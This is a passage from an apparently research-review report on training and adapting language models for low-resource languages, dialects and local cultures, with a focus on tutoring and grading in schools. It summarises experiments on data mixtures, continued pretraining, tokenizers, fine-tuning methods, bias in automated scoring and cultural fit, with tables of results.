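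Developers can also limit repetition directly. Yu, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *AfriqueLLM*, capped each language at about 1 billion tokens and repeated the smaller ones only a few times. This cut Afrikaans from 5.3 billion tokens to 1.07 billion and raised Tswana from 92 million to 368 million. Another option is to accept slightly worse text. In the German experiments, training on a larger, lower-quality collection consistently worked better than repeating a small, high-quality one.

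### How languages help each other and compete

To measure cross-lingual transfer, Longpre and colleagues trained a model on a single language for 42 billion tokens. They then trained another on equal parts of that language and a partner, and counted the tokens it needed to predict the first language equally well:

transfer score = (84 − billions of tokens needed) / 42

If the partner language makes no difference, the mixed model needs 84 billion tokens, half of them in the first language, and the score is 0. The score is 0.5 if the model needs only 63 billion tokens and −0.5 if it needs 105 billion. The researchers measured 80 language pairs this way and estimated the rest of a 38-by-38 table from other training results.

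English was among the five most helpful partners for 19 of the 30 languages in the main results, and French for 16. But the average partner slowed learning, with a mean score of −0.23 for languages that share a script and −0.39 for those that don't. Often one language helped another without being helped in return. Urdu and Pashto did badly with every partner. Telugu would probably get less help than Swahili, because hardly any other language uses the Telugu script, while Swahili shares its letters with English.

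The score measures how well a model predicts text, which is different from knowing facts. In the experiments by Gaber and colleagues, invented facts hardly transferred between English and Arabic. Training on English text might therefore help a model write Telugu without helping it recall in Telugu the science it learned in English.

Languages also compete for a model's limited number of parameters. Conneau and colleagues named this effect the "curse of multilinguality". They trained small models on 7 to 100 languages and tested whether the models could tell if one sentence follows from another. Going from 7 languages to 15 improved the results, especially in low-resource languages. Beyond 15, accuracy fell in all languages, and the average dropped from 71.8% with 7 languages to 67.7% with 100. A larger model trained on 30 languages did as well as the small model trained on 7, so the decline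 was at least partly due to model size.

Longpre and colleagues estimated how much larger a model has to be. They fitted

loss = L₀ + A × K^0.11 / N^a + B × K^(−0.04) / D^b

in which K is the number of languages, N is the number of parameters, D is the amount of text per language, and the other letters are constants. The exponent 0.11 is positive because extra languages take up capacity. The exponent −0.04 is negative because each language needs slightly less text of its own when others are present.

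To cover four times as many languages without performing worse, a model needs 1.4 times as many parameters and 2.74 times as much text in total, which is 32% less text per language. By the same relationship, ten times as many languages would need about 1.75 times the parameters and 5.3 times the text. These are modest increases for a large company. But the calculation assumes every language gets an equal share and doesn't account for repeated text, so it is least reliable for the languages with the least text.

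The curse barely appears in some conditions. In *Revisiting Multilingual Data Mixtures in Language Model Pretraining*, Foroutan, Teiletche and colleagues (2025) trained 3-billion-parameter models on 100 billion tokens. They kept English at 40% and increased the number of other languages from 25 to 400. The table shows average accuracy on English tests, with a margin of error of about 1.9 points.

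| Sampling of the other languages | 25 languages | 400 languages |
|---|---|---|
| In proportion to available text | 50.1% | 49.6% |
| Flattened (α of about 0.3) | 43.2% | 42.1% |

Adding 375 languages made almost no difference to English. The 7-point difference between the rows is harder to explain, because with 25 languages the two models predicted English text equally well. As languages were added, loss in the other languages stayed stable with proportional sampling but rose with flattened sampling. Foroutan and colleagues attribute the rise to the low-quality web text available for many small languages.

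The drawback of proportional sampling is that the smallest of 400 languages take almost nothing from the others only because they get almost no training, so the model probably learns little of them. The best sampling method may also depend on the task. In *Omnilingual ASR* (2025), a speech recognition project covering more than 1,600 languages, error rates in low-resource languages were lowest when every language had an equal share of training.

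Foroutan and colleagues also found that adding English need not worsen results in other languages. When they kept 90 billion tokens of other languages and added English until it made up 60% of the total, results in the other languages hardly changed. When they fixed the total, so that English replaced other text, loss in those languages began to rise once English passed about 40%. The order of training made no lasting difference. Models trained first on only English ended up no better in most other languages than models trained on every language from the start, the approach used for *Apertus* (Hernández-Cano, Hägele and colleagues, 2025), an open model from Swiss universities.

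### Adding languages to an existing model

Few organisations can afford to pretrain a model from scratch, so many take an open model and continue its pretraining on text in the languages they need. Longpre and colleagues compared the two approaches in eight languages. Continuing from a multilingual model gave better results until training reached 144 to 283 billion tokens, after which starting from scratch did better. Yu and colleagues found 2.9 billion tokens of Swahili in three large web collections. A developer would have to repeat that text about 50 times to reach 144 billion tokens, so starting from scratch makes little sense for most low-resource languages.

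Yu and colleagues further pretrained several open models on about 25 billion tokens, mostly in 20 African languages. The table shows the models' scores out of 100 before and after this training. The African average covers the seven kinds of task in AfroBench-Lite, but the prompts included worked examples, so the scores are not comparable with those of Azime and colleagues.

| Model | African languages | Mathematics in African languages | English |
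|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 35.3 → 49.4 | 8.1 → 17.5 | 68.1 → 60.6 |
| Gemma 3 4B | 40.3 → 47.9 | 10.2 → 14.9 | 59.1 → 56.6 |
| Gemma 3 12B | 54.8 → 58.8 | 25.2 → 32.1 | 76.9 → 71.2 |
| Qwen 3 8B | 33.5 → 59.1 | 11.2 → 39.7 | 78.1 → 78.7 |
| Qwen 3 14B | 40.3 → 63.6 | 16.6 → 45.0 | 83.4 → 79.9 |

The Qwen models gained the most, although they had started with little support for African languages. Three-quarters of Gemma 3 12B's average improvement came from translation, and without that task it gained only 1.2 points. Its English score fell by 5.7 points, so the gap between English and African languages probably shrank mainly because its English got worse. That would be a poor result for a school whose pupils use both.

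The kind of training text mattered as well as the amount. When Yu and colleagues trained Gemma 3 12B on ordinary text alone, its translation score rose from 52.5 to 65.8, but its mathematics score fell from 24.1 to 23.8 and its school knowledge score from 48.2 to 46.7. They then added computer code, mathematics in English and a small amount of machine-translated material, which raised mathematics to 30.9 and knowledge to 48.5. Google's own fine-tuned version of the same model, without the extra African text, scored 36.5 in mathematics. The adapted models did not have that fine-tuning, so the experiment does not show how well a model would do with both the fine-tuning and the extra text.

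Yu and colleagues also tested how leaving languages out of training affects performance in them. They trained two versions of Qwen 3.5 4B, one on the original 20 African languages and one on those 20 plus 30 more. Tests were available for five of the 30 added languages: Ewe, Lingala, Luganda, Twi and Wolof. In these five, the version trained on 20 languages averaged 32.0, about the same as the unadapted model (32.3), while the version trained on 50 averaged 48.6. Both versions averaged 58.3 in the original 20, so adding languages did not lower the average score in those.

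This result also shows that a long list of supported languages can mean little. Qwen 3.5 officially supports 201 languages, but pupils who speak Wolof or Lingala would have gained nothing from the extra training in 20 related or neighbouring languages.

The results for Southeast Asian languages are harder to interpret. *SEA-LION-v4.8* (2026), a report by AI Singapore, describes two models based on Nvidia's Nemotron 3. The developers tested them in seven languages and scored them on a scale where random guessing gets 0.

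| Language | 30 billion parameters, before → after | 120 billion parameters, before → after |
|---|---|---|
| Burmese | 3.2 → 10.6 | 5.0 → 31.4 |
| Tamil | 22.5 → 33.1 | 21.8 → 56.4 |
| Filipino | 55.5 → 61.8 | 66.9 → 71.0 |
| Thai | 62.9 → 62.6 | 56.6 → 68.7 |
| Vietnamese | 60.7 → 64.9 | 55.3 → 70.4 |
| Malay | 58.0 → 62.1 | 68.7 → 73.3 |
| Indonesian | 65.4 → 65.9 | 70.8 → 73.1 |

The weakest languages gained most, but it is unclear which part of the training helped them. After the continued pretraining, the developers fine-tuned both models on regional examples and had a much larger Nemotron model correct their answers. The larger of the two models gained more, even though its continued pretraining used only 33.5 billion tokens, compared with 150 billion for the smaller one. The amount of pretraining text therefore can't be the main reason one model gained more than the other.

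A better average can also hide losses in school knowledge. The smaller model's knowledge score fell from 61.6 to 53.3 in Malay and from 63.3 to 55.5 in Vietnamese. In Burmese it reached only 0.7, barely better than guessing.

### Adding tokens

Training a model on more text does not change how it splits text into tokens. Developers build most tokenizers by repeatedly merging sequences of characters that often occur together. To add a language to an existing model, they can continue the merging on text in that language, as *In-Place Tokenizer Expansion for Pre-trained LLMs* (2026) describes for Hindi and Thai. Each new token combines old ones, so developers can base its starting values on those the model has learned for the old tokens. The model then needs further training to use the new tokens well. *A Sovereign, Indic-First, Reasoning Model* (2026) describes adding 32,000 tokens for eight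 Indian languages, including Telugu, to a list of 131,072.

Such changes clearly lower costs, but there is less evidence that they improve answers. *A Multi-Word Tokenizer for 204 Languages That Needs Fewer Tokens Than GPT-4o's* (2026) presents a tokenizer that needs about a quarter fewer tokens than GPT-4o's for a typical Indian language. Its developers have not yet trained a model with it.

In the most direct comparison, which is now old, Conneau and colleagues increased a model's token list from 32,000 to 256,000 entries and shrank the rest of the model to keep its total size constant. Average accuracy rose by 2.8 points. But 32,000 entries is very short by today's standards for a model that covers 100 languages, so the benefit of a longer list could be smaller now.

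The SEA-LION developers suspect that tokenization limited performance in some of their languages. They kept Nvidia's tokenizer, which splits Tamil, Khmer and Lao into about five times as many tokens as an earlier SEA-LION tokenizer did. The larger model still gained 34.5 points in Tamil, so a model can improve a lot despite an inefficient tokenizer. Training the same model with each tokenizer would show how much the choice affects performance.

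### Multilingual fine-tuning

Developers can add languages most easily during fine-tuning, by translating a few thousand existing examples. In *English is Not All You Need*, Dhaliwal, Chaurasia and colleagues (2026) tested this in 220 training runs on Qwen 3 and Gemma 3 models with up to 8 billion parameters. The two tasks were primary-school mathematics, with 10,000 worked solutions in each language, and writing correctly formatted requests to other software.

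Adding a second language to English-only training raised mathematics accuracy in that language by a median of 8.4 points. It also raised accuracy by 1.6 points in languages that were not in the training examples, and by 3.4 points in English. Some of these gains may come from doubling the number of training examples rather than from the second language itself. Adding 10,000 reworded English solutions instead of the second language would have tested this.

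As more languages were added to the training mixture, performance in a given language depended less on whether that language was included. In Spanish and Japanese, models trained on six or nine other languages did at least as well as models trained on English and the language being tested. In low-resource languages such as Bengali and Swahili, training on nine other languages matched direct training in only 62.5% of comparisons and never beat it. None of the mixtures included Telugu, so the experiment could not measure how much Telugu training examples would have helped.

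Fine-tuning can also change the language in which a model works out its answers, which matters if a pupil or teacher reads the working. In *Building Multilingual Bridges*, Mofakhami, Sahu and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned two versions of a small model on the same problems. They trained one only on reasoning written in English. They trained the other mostly on English reasoning but added translated reasoning in 44 other languages, usually no more than about 5,000 examples in each. On primary-school mathematics in languages other than English, the English-only version reasoned in the language of the question 0.8% of the time, and the multilingual version did so 96.5% of the time.

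The change lowered accuracy by at most 2 to 3 points on five of six tests. On the sixth, which included competition mathematics, accuracy fell from 18.6% to 11.1%. Mofakhami and colleagues also compared training on one, two or ten languages besides English. Accuracy stayed about the same, and models trained on more languages more often reasoned in the language of the question, even when their training included no reasoning examples in that language. A developer might therefore get a model to show its reasoning in readable Telugu without translating thousands of solutions into Telugu.

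### General scaling or targeted data?

Some evidence suggests that better general models can raise performance in low-resource languages without training aimed at those languages. Competition between languages eases as models grow. In Dhaliwal and colleagues' results, a model ten times larger scored about 30 points higher, while including the test language in fine-tuning added about 9 points. Newer models can also do better at the same size. Before Yu and colleagues' training on African languages, Qwen 3.5 4B scored 46.0 in the 20 African languages, compared with 31.5 for Qwen 3 4B.

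However, higher scores do not always mean a smaller gap. The 30 points are an average over all the languages tested, including English, and Romanou and colleagues found no reliable evidence that the gap narrows as open models grow. The rise in commercial models' Yoruba scores also does not show that scaling was enough, because size, training text and reasoning may all have changed between versions, and a developer may have deliberately added a lot of Yoruba text.

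The evidence for targeted data is firmer, because Yu and colleagues changed only the training languages and saw a 16.6-point difference in the five they added. Training on African text also cut the older Qwen model's gap with the newer one from 14.5 points to 2.2. The adapted Qwen 3 14B scored 63.6 in African languages, while the general-purpose Gemma 3 27B, almost twice its size, scored 60.7. This is useful for a school that needs to run a small model on its own computers.

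Covering many languages from the start has had more mixed results in small models. In *Tiny Aya*, Salamanca, Üstün and colleagues (2026) present a model with 3.35 billion parameters trained on 70 languages. Mofakhami and colleagues built a reasoning version that was more than 25% more accurate than Qwen3.5-4B in the languages with the least web text, and slightly less accurate in those with the most. But they forced Qwen to reason in the question's language, which lowered its accuracy on most tests. *Assessing the Impact of Language Disparity on Multilingual Linguistic Ability* (2026) found that Tiny Aya did worse in low- and mid-resource languages than other models with up to 9 billion parameters.

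The two approaches can work together, and which one to choose depends largely on how much of the language is already in general training data. A developer serving Yoruba speakers may get most of the benefit by switching to a newer model. For Wolof, someone probably has to collect text and add it to the training data.

It is unknown how much either approach improves teaching. Mofakhami and colleagues came closest to measuring this by having GPT-4.1 judge open-ended writing in many languages, but the test did not require finding a pupil's mistake or withholding an answer. Gupta and colleagues' Czech results showed that good accuracy in a language does not guarantee good tutoring in it.

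## What does further training on local teaching material, culture or dialect add?

Additional Yoruba or Telugu training text may not include any examples of teaching. Developers can fine-tune an existing model on lessons, graded answers or dialect text. The clearest gains are on narrow tasks that closely resemble the training examples. The evidence that fine-tuning teaches a model a dialect or a culture is much weaker.

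### Three methods

In supervised fine-tuning, a developer trains a model on requests paired with good replies, which makes the model more likely to produce those replies. A few thousand pairs can be enough for one task. Few languages have that many recorded lessons, so developers often have a larger model write the pairs. For *Soro* (2026), a chatbot for Tajik, Gemini 2.5 Flash wrote 40,000 examples in a teacher's style, based on passages from secondary-school textbooks and other local sources. Native speakers corrected or removed the faulty ones.

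Preference training uses pairs of replies to the same request, one better than the other. The most common method is direct preference optimisation (DPO). Doan, Nguyen and colleagues (2026), in *ConnectED*, a lesson-planning system for Vietnam, write its loss for each pair as

loss = −log σ(β × [log P(preferred reply) − log P(rejected reply)])

Here P is the probability the model gives to a reply, σ converts any number into one between 0 and 1, and β sets how strongly the difference counts. If both replies are equally likely, the loss is 0.69, and it falls towards zero as the preferred reply becomes more likely. The standard version measures both probabilities relative to the model before training, which discourages the trained model from drifting too far from the original.

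Low-rank adaptation (LoRA) is a cheaper way to carry out either kind of training, using the same kinds of data. It leaves the model's original numbers alone and trains a small add-on, called an adapter. If W is one of the model's grids of numbers, LoRA replaces it with

W + (α / r) × B × A

where A and B are two thin grids, r is their width and α is a scaling factor. A grid of 4,096 by 4,096 holds 16.8 million numbers, but with r = 16 the adapter for it has only about 131,000, or 0.8% as many. Czolgowski and Iyasele (2026), in *Cultural Misalignment in Large Language Models*, trained an adapter for an 11-billion-parameter model on 1,180 examples in under 14 minutes, using one graphics processor. A developer can also switch an adapter off, so any damage it does to other languages or subjects is reversible.

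### A language tutor built from dictionaries

Many languages with little digital text do have a dictionary. In *AFRILANGTUTOR*, Belay, Nahin and colleagues (2026) used dictionaries to create training data for ten African languages, including Amharic and Zulu. They scanned printed dictionaries and copied online ones, and native speakers checked the resulting 194,792 entries. Gemini 2.5 Pro then turned entries into 37,695 conversations between a learner and a tutor, including quizzes, role-play and error correction.

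They also made 31,034 preference pairs. In each pair, Gemini wrote the better reply and a small Llama or Gemma model wrote the worse one. Some of the learners' questions were deliberately misspelled, vague or based on a false assumption about a word, so that the tutor would learn to handle such questions.

The researchers trained Llama 3 8B and Gemma 3 12B on this data and tested them on about 1,000 items per language. They used no dictionary entry for both training and testing. GPT-5.2 judged how well the replies followed the request, how completely they taught the point, how accurate the language and culture were, and how naturally they read. A second measure, chrF++, counts how many short sequences of letters and words a reply shares with a reference answer.

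| Training | Llama 3 8B, judge | Llama 3 8B, chrF++ | Gemma 3 12B, judge | Gemma 3 12B, chrF++ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 58.5% | 25.5 | 59.9% | 26.8 |
| Preference only | – | 25.9 | – | 28.1 |
| Supervised only | – | 28.5 | – | 34.0 |
| Both | 69.9% | 30.0 | 65.9% | 35.9 |

The judge rated replies from 1 to 7, and the lowest rating converts to 25%, so the gains are about 0.9 points for Llama and 0.5 for Gemma on the original scale. The two measures rank the trained models differently. chrF++ mainly measures how closely replies resemble the training data, so the judge's ratings probably better indicate how well the models teach.

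Belay and colleagues conclude that preference training works only after supervised fine-tuning. Their additional results make this less certain, because Llama reached 29.6 on chrF++ with preference training alone under different settings. In the supervised stage, LoRA did almost as well as retraining all of Llama's weights (28.5 against 28.9).

Native speakers also graded 100 samples in each language, and on most criteria they gave higher marks than GPT-5.2. The differences were largest for completeness of teaching and accuracy of language, especially in Yoruba and Zulu. GPT-5.2 may therefore underrate good replies in these languages. But there are no human marks for the models before training, so it is unclear whether native speakers would have noticed the same improvement.

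The comparison with the original models is fair, since only the training differs, but the tests included no leading commercial model, not even Gemini 2.5 Pro, which generated the training conversations. A school with a good internet connection might do better by using Gemini directly. The researchers also didn't test whether the models lost other abilities.

The tutor also serves a different learner from the pupil in Telangana, because it explains African languages in English to English-speaking beginners. This may be one reason why the models that Yu and colleagues had trained on African text did much worse here than the models they were built from. They scored only 32% to 41%, so more text in a language evidently doesn't turn a model into a tutor.

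*TRACE-BN* (2026) describes a tutor for Bangla speakers learning English, with explanations in Bangla. Its developers trained an adapter for Qwen3-0.6B, which is small enough to work offline, on 4,099 examples that follow a curriculum. On 432 held-out items, the share of replies in the required format rose from 85.4% to 95.8%, and chrF++ rose from 15.3 to 34.8. The model learned the form of a lesson, but neither metric measures how often its explanations were correct.

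### A model for Vietnam's curriculum

ConnectED uses VietEduQwen, a version of Qwen3-8B trained on Vietnamese school material. Doan and colleagues combined official textbooks, national exam material and 700 Wikipedia articles with examples of how to respond to unsafe requests from pupils. For preference training, they collected replies from several models, including Qwen3-8B and Gemini 3 Flash, and had Gemini 3 Pro rank the replies. They kept a supervised term in the loss to preserve the model's factual accuracy while its teaching style improved.

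They tested it on 3,119 questions in eight subjects from Vietnam's 2025 national high school exam.

| Model | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Gemma 2 9B | 78.7% |
| Qwen3-8B, before training | 80.9% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 85.4% |
| VietEduQwen, supervised only | 85.9% |
| VietEduQwen, full training | 87.0% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 87.7% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 88.7% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 92.5% |

Training cut the number of wrong answers by about a third. Most of the gain came from supervised training, and preference training added about 35 correct answers. The improvement is too large to be chance, but some of it could come from test questions that leaked into the training data, which included exam material. Doan and colleagues acknowledge that they can't entirely exclude an overlap. Accuracy rose with each of the four passes through the data, as it would if the model were memorising some of the questions.

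The largest gains were in mathematics, physics and chemistry. Accuracy in English stayed close to that of the best models, but the researchers did not test other languages or general abilities. In a sample of 200 remaining errors, 41% came from mistakes in multi-step calculations and 33% from failing to combine ideas from different parts of the textbook. More Vietnamese text may not fix either kind of error.

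Preference training may have improved the model's manner more than its accuracy. Two annotators rated the teaching quality of 50 replies as high for the full model and medium for the supervised-only version. They rated the original Qwen "very low", which is not on the paper's three-level scale.

Gemini 3 Pro, a general model from late 2025, beat VietEduQwen by 5.5 points. But VietEduQwen has only 8 billion parameters, so a school could run it on its own hardware and still get results close to those of Gemini 3 Flash.

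ConnectED combines training with a lesson-planning process whose stages follow the education ministry's rules, and a teacher approves each stage. In a survey of 18 teachers, satisfaction averaged 4.7 out of 5 with the full system and 3.6 when the same model received ordinary prompts. The paper reports that preparing a 45-minute lesson took 15 to 20 minutes in one section and 30 to 45 in another, compared with three to four hours by hand. The researchers did not measure whether pupils learned more.

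### How many English learners' answers does a grader need?

Developers also train models to grade. If most of the training answers come from fluent pupils, the model might misjudge English learners. Guo, Wang and colleagues tested this in *Artificial Intelligence Bias on English Language Learners in Automatic Scoring* (2025). They used short written answers from California's grade 8 science test, which human graders had scored 0, 1 or 2, and BERT, a small model from 2018 that classifies text instead of writing it.

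For each of 21 questions, the researchers trained four graders on the same number of answers: one on English learners' answers, one on other pupils' answers, one on equal numbers of both, and one on the natural mix, in which about 15% of pupils were English learners. They then compared the score gap between English learners and other pupils with the gap in the human scores. The table gives the median gap in points, by the number of English learners' answers available per question.

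| Scores from | About 30,000 answers | About 1,000 answers | About 200 answers | Accuracy with about 200 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human graders | 0.54 | 0.33 | 0.49 | – |
| Natural mix | 0.54 | 0.34 | 0.47 | 76.1% |
| Equal numbers | 0.54 | 0.31 | 0.37 | 76.4% |
| English learners only | 0.52 | 0.28 | 0.14 | 53.9% |
| Other pupils only | 0.55 | 0.34 | 0.43 | 74.3% |

Significant differences appeared only when the grader was trained on about 200 answers. At that size, training on equal numbers of answers from English learners and other students, or on English learners' answers alone, made the gap between the groups smaller than in the human scores. But the grader trained only on English learners was wrong almost half the time, so its smaller gap does not necessarily mean it was fairer. On at least one question its scores showed no gap at all, as would happen if it gave every answer the same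 score. English learners' answers got lower scores on average, so the training data for this grader probably included too few good answers for it to recognise them.

Guo and colleagues conclude that with enough data there is no bias. Their evidence for 1,000 answers is weak, because that group had only five questions, too few for their test for score gaps to produce a *p*-value below 0.06, however large the gaps are. They also measured accuracy for all pupils together. If a grader were 10 points less accurate for English learners than for other pupils, overall accuracy would fall by only 1.5 points.

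The result is still a reason not to assume that a balanced training set is fairer when there are few answers. It may not apply to essays, where language counts towards the mark. Gayed found a scoring offset between writers with different first languages even after fine-tuning a much newer model on 480 essays. Guo and colleagues did not compare BERT with a general language model, so we can't tell from their study whether a school still needs to train its own grader.

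### Training on dialect made by rule

Little text exists in most dialects, so researchers have made training data with the same kind of grammar rules that Pan and colleagues used for tests. *Multi-VALUE* (2022), which introduced the rewriting program, proposed using it for both training and testing. Native speakers had checked the program's rules.

*TADA* (Held, Ziems and Yang, 2023) trained adapters on 1,000 standard English sentences and dialect versions of them generated by rules. The adapters learned to make the model's internal representation of each dialect sentence match that of the standard one. The model was RoBERTa, a small model from 2019, and its scores were averaged over seven language tasks. Its average on standard English was 83.5.

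| Variety | Without adapter | With adapter |
|---|---|---|
| African American English | 74.7 | 77.5 |
| Indian English | 74.4 | 74.7 |
| Nigerian English | 76.3 | 76.7 |
| Singaporean English | 70.9 | 74.8 |

The adapter closed about a third of the gap for African American and Singaporean English and almost none of it for the other two. Most of the improvement came from one task, judging whether a sentence is grammatical. For African American English, the average gain on the other six tasks was less than 1 point. The grammar task is also a doubtful test of dialect. *VALUE* (2022) left it out when collecting translations from dialect speakers, because it was unclear how to translate sentences that are ungrammatical on purpose.

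Training on dialect examples of each task worked better in African American English, averaging 80.8, but a developer would have to repeat the training for every task. *DADA* (2023) instead combines adapters for separate grammatical features to suit the dialect, and reports improvements in five varieties of English. Held and colleagues were unsure how well their adapter would perform on natural dialect, which also differs in topic and style.

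Later research gives some reason for doubt. *Metric-Construction Coupling Inflates Measured Synthetic Dialect Recovery* (2026) reports an experiment with Korean dialects that increased the number of rule-generated training examples from 8,600 to 26,600. The model became much better at identifying which region a text came from, but its ability to understand and write dialect hardly changed. The rules came from spoken conversation, and the written sentences often contained nothing they could change. Even applying the rules at every opportunity didn't make the text as dialectal as real speech.

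*DiaLLM* continued the pretraining of three models on about 20 million tokens of speech and writing from real speakers of 18 varieties of English, then fine-tuned them on general instructions. The table shows scores before and after both steps. The last two rows use texts by Australian, British and Indian writers.

| Test | Qwen3 8B | Llama 3.1 8B | Gemma 3 4B |
|---|---|---|---|
| General reasoning | 70.0 → 53.7 | 46.5 → 45.6 | 48.7 → 40.3 |
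| Language tasks, standard English | 68.4 → 64.0 | 52.9 → 49.3 | 62.8 → 50.8 |
| Language tasks, rule-made African American English | 56.1 → 65.6 | 43.2 → 43.8 | 52.8 → 43.7 |
| Recognising sentiment in real texts | 86.1 → 90.2 | 87.1 → 84.7 | 85.2 → 82.5 |
| Recognising sarcasm in real texts | 37.5 → 41.5 | 38.3 → 38.4 | 34.4 → 25.8 |

Only Qwen improved clearly on real texts, and it lost 16 points in general reasoning, which a further round of preference training recovered. Its score on rule-generated African American English fell to 50.3 after the dialect stage and rose only after training on general instructions, so the dialect text cannot explain the gain. Training a version on the instructions without the dialect text would have shown what the dialect stage contributed. *DiaLLM* also cites a 2025 study by Khan and colleagues in which further pretraining narrowed the gap for Québec French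 with limited losses elsewhere.

Making a model write in dialect is a separate aim. After Llama was fine-tuned on rule-generated dialect text, people judged its replies more dialectal than the ordinary version's in 84% of comparisons for Indian English and 87% for Northern British English, but 48% for Australian English, excluding ties. Training the model to use as many listed dialect features as possible brought no clear further improvement, so counting features is a poor way to predict what speakers will recognise as dialect.

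None of these studies tested school questions in a pupil's own words or compared the adapted models with a leading general model. Leading general models have not solved the problem either. GPT-5.5 still lost about 3 points on the questions that speakers of African American English rewrote.

### Training on surveys and stories

A tool can write fluent Hindi that still reflects an American way of life. *CultureLLM* (2024) tried to correct this by fine-tuning models on answers to the World Values Survey and on generated variants of those answers. The survey asks people in many countries about family, religion and politics. The paper produced one model for each culture and one for all of them.

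Adilazuarda, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *From Surveys to Narratives*, examined whether such training keeps cultures apart. They trained a separate adapter for each of ten cultures and tested every adapter on recognising offensive language in all ten. Their measure of distinctness is

distinctness = average over cultures of (score of the culture's own adapter / score of the best adapter for that culture)

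The stories describe everyday situations and what local etiquette requires. The table shows the results for Llama 3.1 8B. A value of 1 means that each culture's own adapter scores highest on its texts. If the Korean adapter scored 30 on Korean texts and the Turkish one scored 40, Korea would contribute 30/40, or 0.75.

| Training data | Distinctness | Offensive language (out of 100) | MMLU (out of 100) |
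|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 30.0 | 45.4 |
| Survey | 0.76 | 29.6 | 42.8 |
| Stories | 0.85 | 38.4 | 19.6 |
| Survey and stories | 0.89 | 40.9 | 50.4 |
| Survey, stories and Wikipedia | 0.76 | 38.2 | 52.6 |

Training on survey answers alone did not help, but adding stories to them did. Training on stories without the survey answers severely lowered the MMLU score, probably because the model stopped following the instructions for answering. Some gains may come from fewer unusable replies, whose share in the offensive language test fell from 21.2% to 10.8% after survey training. That drop would raise a score even if the model understood the culture no better. On Qwen2.5 7B, adding stories to the survey answers changed little.

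Improving the fit for one group can also worsen it for another. Czolgowski and Iyasele compared models' answers on religion with those of 63 groups in China, Slovakia and the United States. The five groups that Bielik, a Polish model, matched worst were all American, so they trained it on those groups' answers to questions about other subjects. The mismatch for those groups fell by 16.8%, but the five worst-matched groups were now made up of older Chinese people. Before this training, the models did not favour their home countries, and the Chinese model Qwen3-4B matched Chinese respondents worst of all.

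### Fluent in Hindi, closer to American opinion

Regional models have had far more training in local languages than these adapters, so they should show whether training in a language also teaches a model the culture. *Fluent but Foreign* (Agarwal, Sitaram and colleagues, 2025) compared six models built for India with six global ones. Four of the Indian models were built on known base models that were also in the study, which allows a fair comparison. The table shows accuracy on 46 questions about Indian customs and 20 about American ones.

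| Base model → Indian model | Indian customs | American customs |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B → Gajendra | 57% → 45% | 69% → 59% |
| Llama 2 7B → Airavata | 57% → 52% | 69% → 70% |
| Gemma 7B → Aryabhatta | 50% → 53% | 82% → 74% |
| Mistral 3.1 24B → Sarvam-M | 81% → 79% | 92% → 87% |

Agarwal and colleagues report that most of these changes are statistically significant, but each Indian question is worth about 2 points, so the scores of Aryabhatta and Sarvam-M each changed by about one question. It is safer to conclude that regional training produced no clear gain in knowledge of Indian customs. The larger Mistral model scored far higher than the smaller ones before any Indian training.

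The models' answers to questions about values leaned the same way. On 94 survey questions that divide Indians and Americans, no Indian model was significantly closer to Indian opinion, and three were closer to American opinion. When asked whether military rule would be a good way to govern, 17% of Indians and 63% of Americans answered "very bad". Sarvam-M gave that answer 98% of the time. Asking the questions in Hindi or telling the model to answer as an average Indian made little difference.

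A tutoring tool's answers don't need to match a country's average opinion on military rule, and a civics teacher might prefer a tool that explains the range of views. Knowledge of customs and help with writing are more relevant to schools. In another part of the study, 115 Indians wrote short texts on subjects such as their favourite festival or food, some with suggestions from GPT-4o or Sarvam-M. Both models suggested Westernised or exoticised descriptions. A pupil who accepted them could describe a family festival as a foreign visitor would.

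Agarwal and colleagues blame a shortage of text rooted in Indian life, especially in pretraining data. *Benchmarking Frontier LLMs on Arabic Cultural and Sociolinguistic Knowledge* (2026) cites a similar explanation for Arabic models, many of which were trained on machine-translated text. A model trained on a translated American lesson learns the local words for Thanksgiving and baseball, but not which holidays local children celebrate or which games they play.

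## Can prompting, translation or retrieval replace training?

Prompting, translation and retrieval can only partly replace training. Translating questions into English can help a model use information that it fails to use in a low-resource language, and retrieval can base its output on a syllabus. But both methods need a model or translation program that can already interpret what the pupil wrote.

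A school in Telangana that can't train a model has three cheaper options, none of which changes the model. It can write the tool's instructions in English and tell the tool to answer in Telugu, since models usually follow detailed instructions best in English. It can have a program translate the pupil's question into English for the model and translate the answer back. Or it can use retrieval, which looks up passages in the textbook or syllabus and adds them to the prompt. A developer can combine these options.

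### Which language for the instructions?

*Simulating LLM-to-LLM Tutoring for Multilingual Math Feedback* (Tonga, Srivatsa and colleagues, 2025) tested how one model tutors another. Two small models, Mistral 7B and the more multilingual Aya 8B, played the student and tried 250 school mathematics problems in each of 11 languages. When the student got one wrong, a Llama model was given the problem, the wrong solution and the right answer, and wrote a hint. The student then tried again. The study covered 352 settings, which combined the 11 languages with two students, two tutors, two languages for the student's instructions and four ways of producing the hint.

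The researchers measured the relative rise in the student's accuracy:

student gain = (accuracy after hint − accuracy before) / accuracy before × 100%

Gains in low-resource languages look large partly because the students start so low. The gains are relative, so a student that improves from 10% to 12% gains 20%, while one that improves from 70% to 77% gains only 10%, although it solved more additional problems. The table shows the average gains in Bengali, Swahili, Telugu and Thai with the larger tutor, Llama 3.3 70B.

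| How the tutor produced the hint | Student's instructions in the language of the problem | Student's instructions in English |
|---|---|---|
| Prompted in English, hint in English | 19.9% | 40.5% |
| Prompted in the native language, hint in the native language | 17.7% | 12.3% |
| Prompted in English, English hint machine-translated | 11.8% | 11.1% |
| Prompted in English, hint in the native language | 11.5% | 28.3% |

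The abstract stresses that hints help most in low-resource languages when they match the student's native language. This is hard to reconcile with the first row, where native-language hints beat translated ones in the first column but English hints beat both. The paper also concludes that English hints are generally preferable.

A simulated student may also read English better than a child does, so a pupil at a Telugu-medium school could get nothing from an English hint that helps Mistral. But the simulated students' English can't fully explain the results. With instructions in the problem's language, Mistral gained more from native-language hints than from English ones (14.9% against 12.1%), while the more multilingual Aya gained more from English hints (27.6% against 20.5%).

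The last row tests English instructions, the first of the three remedies, which ranked last in one column and second in the other. Most of that difference comes from Mistral, whose gain rose from 5.6% to 43.1% when its own instructions changed to English. Mistral struggled with Telugu and Bengali, and a student model that solves almost no problems can double its score with a handful of extra correct answers, so the table is weak evidence for or against English instructions.

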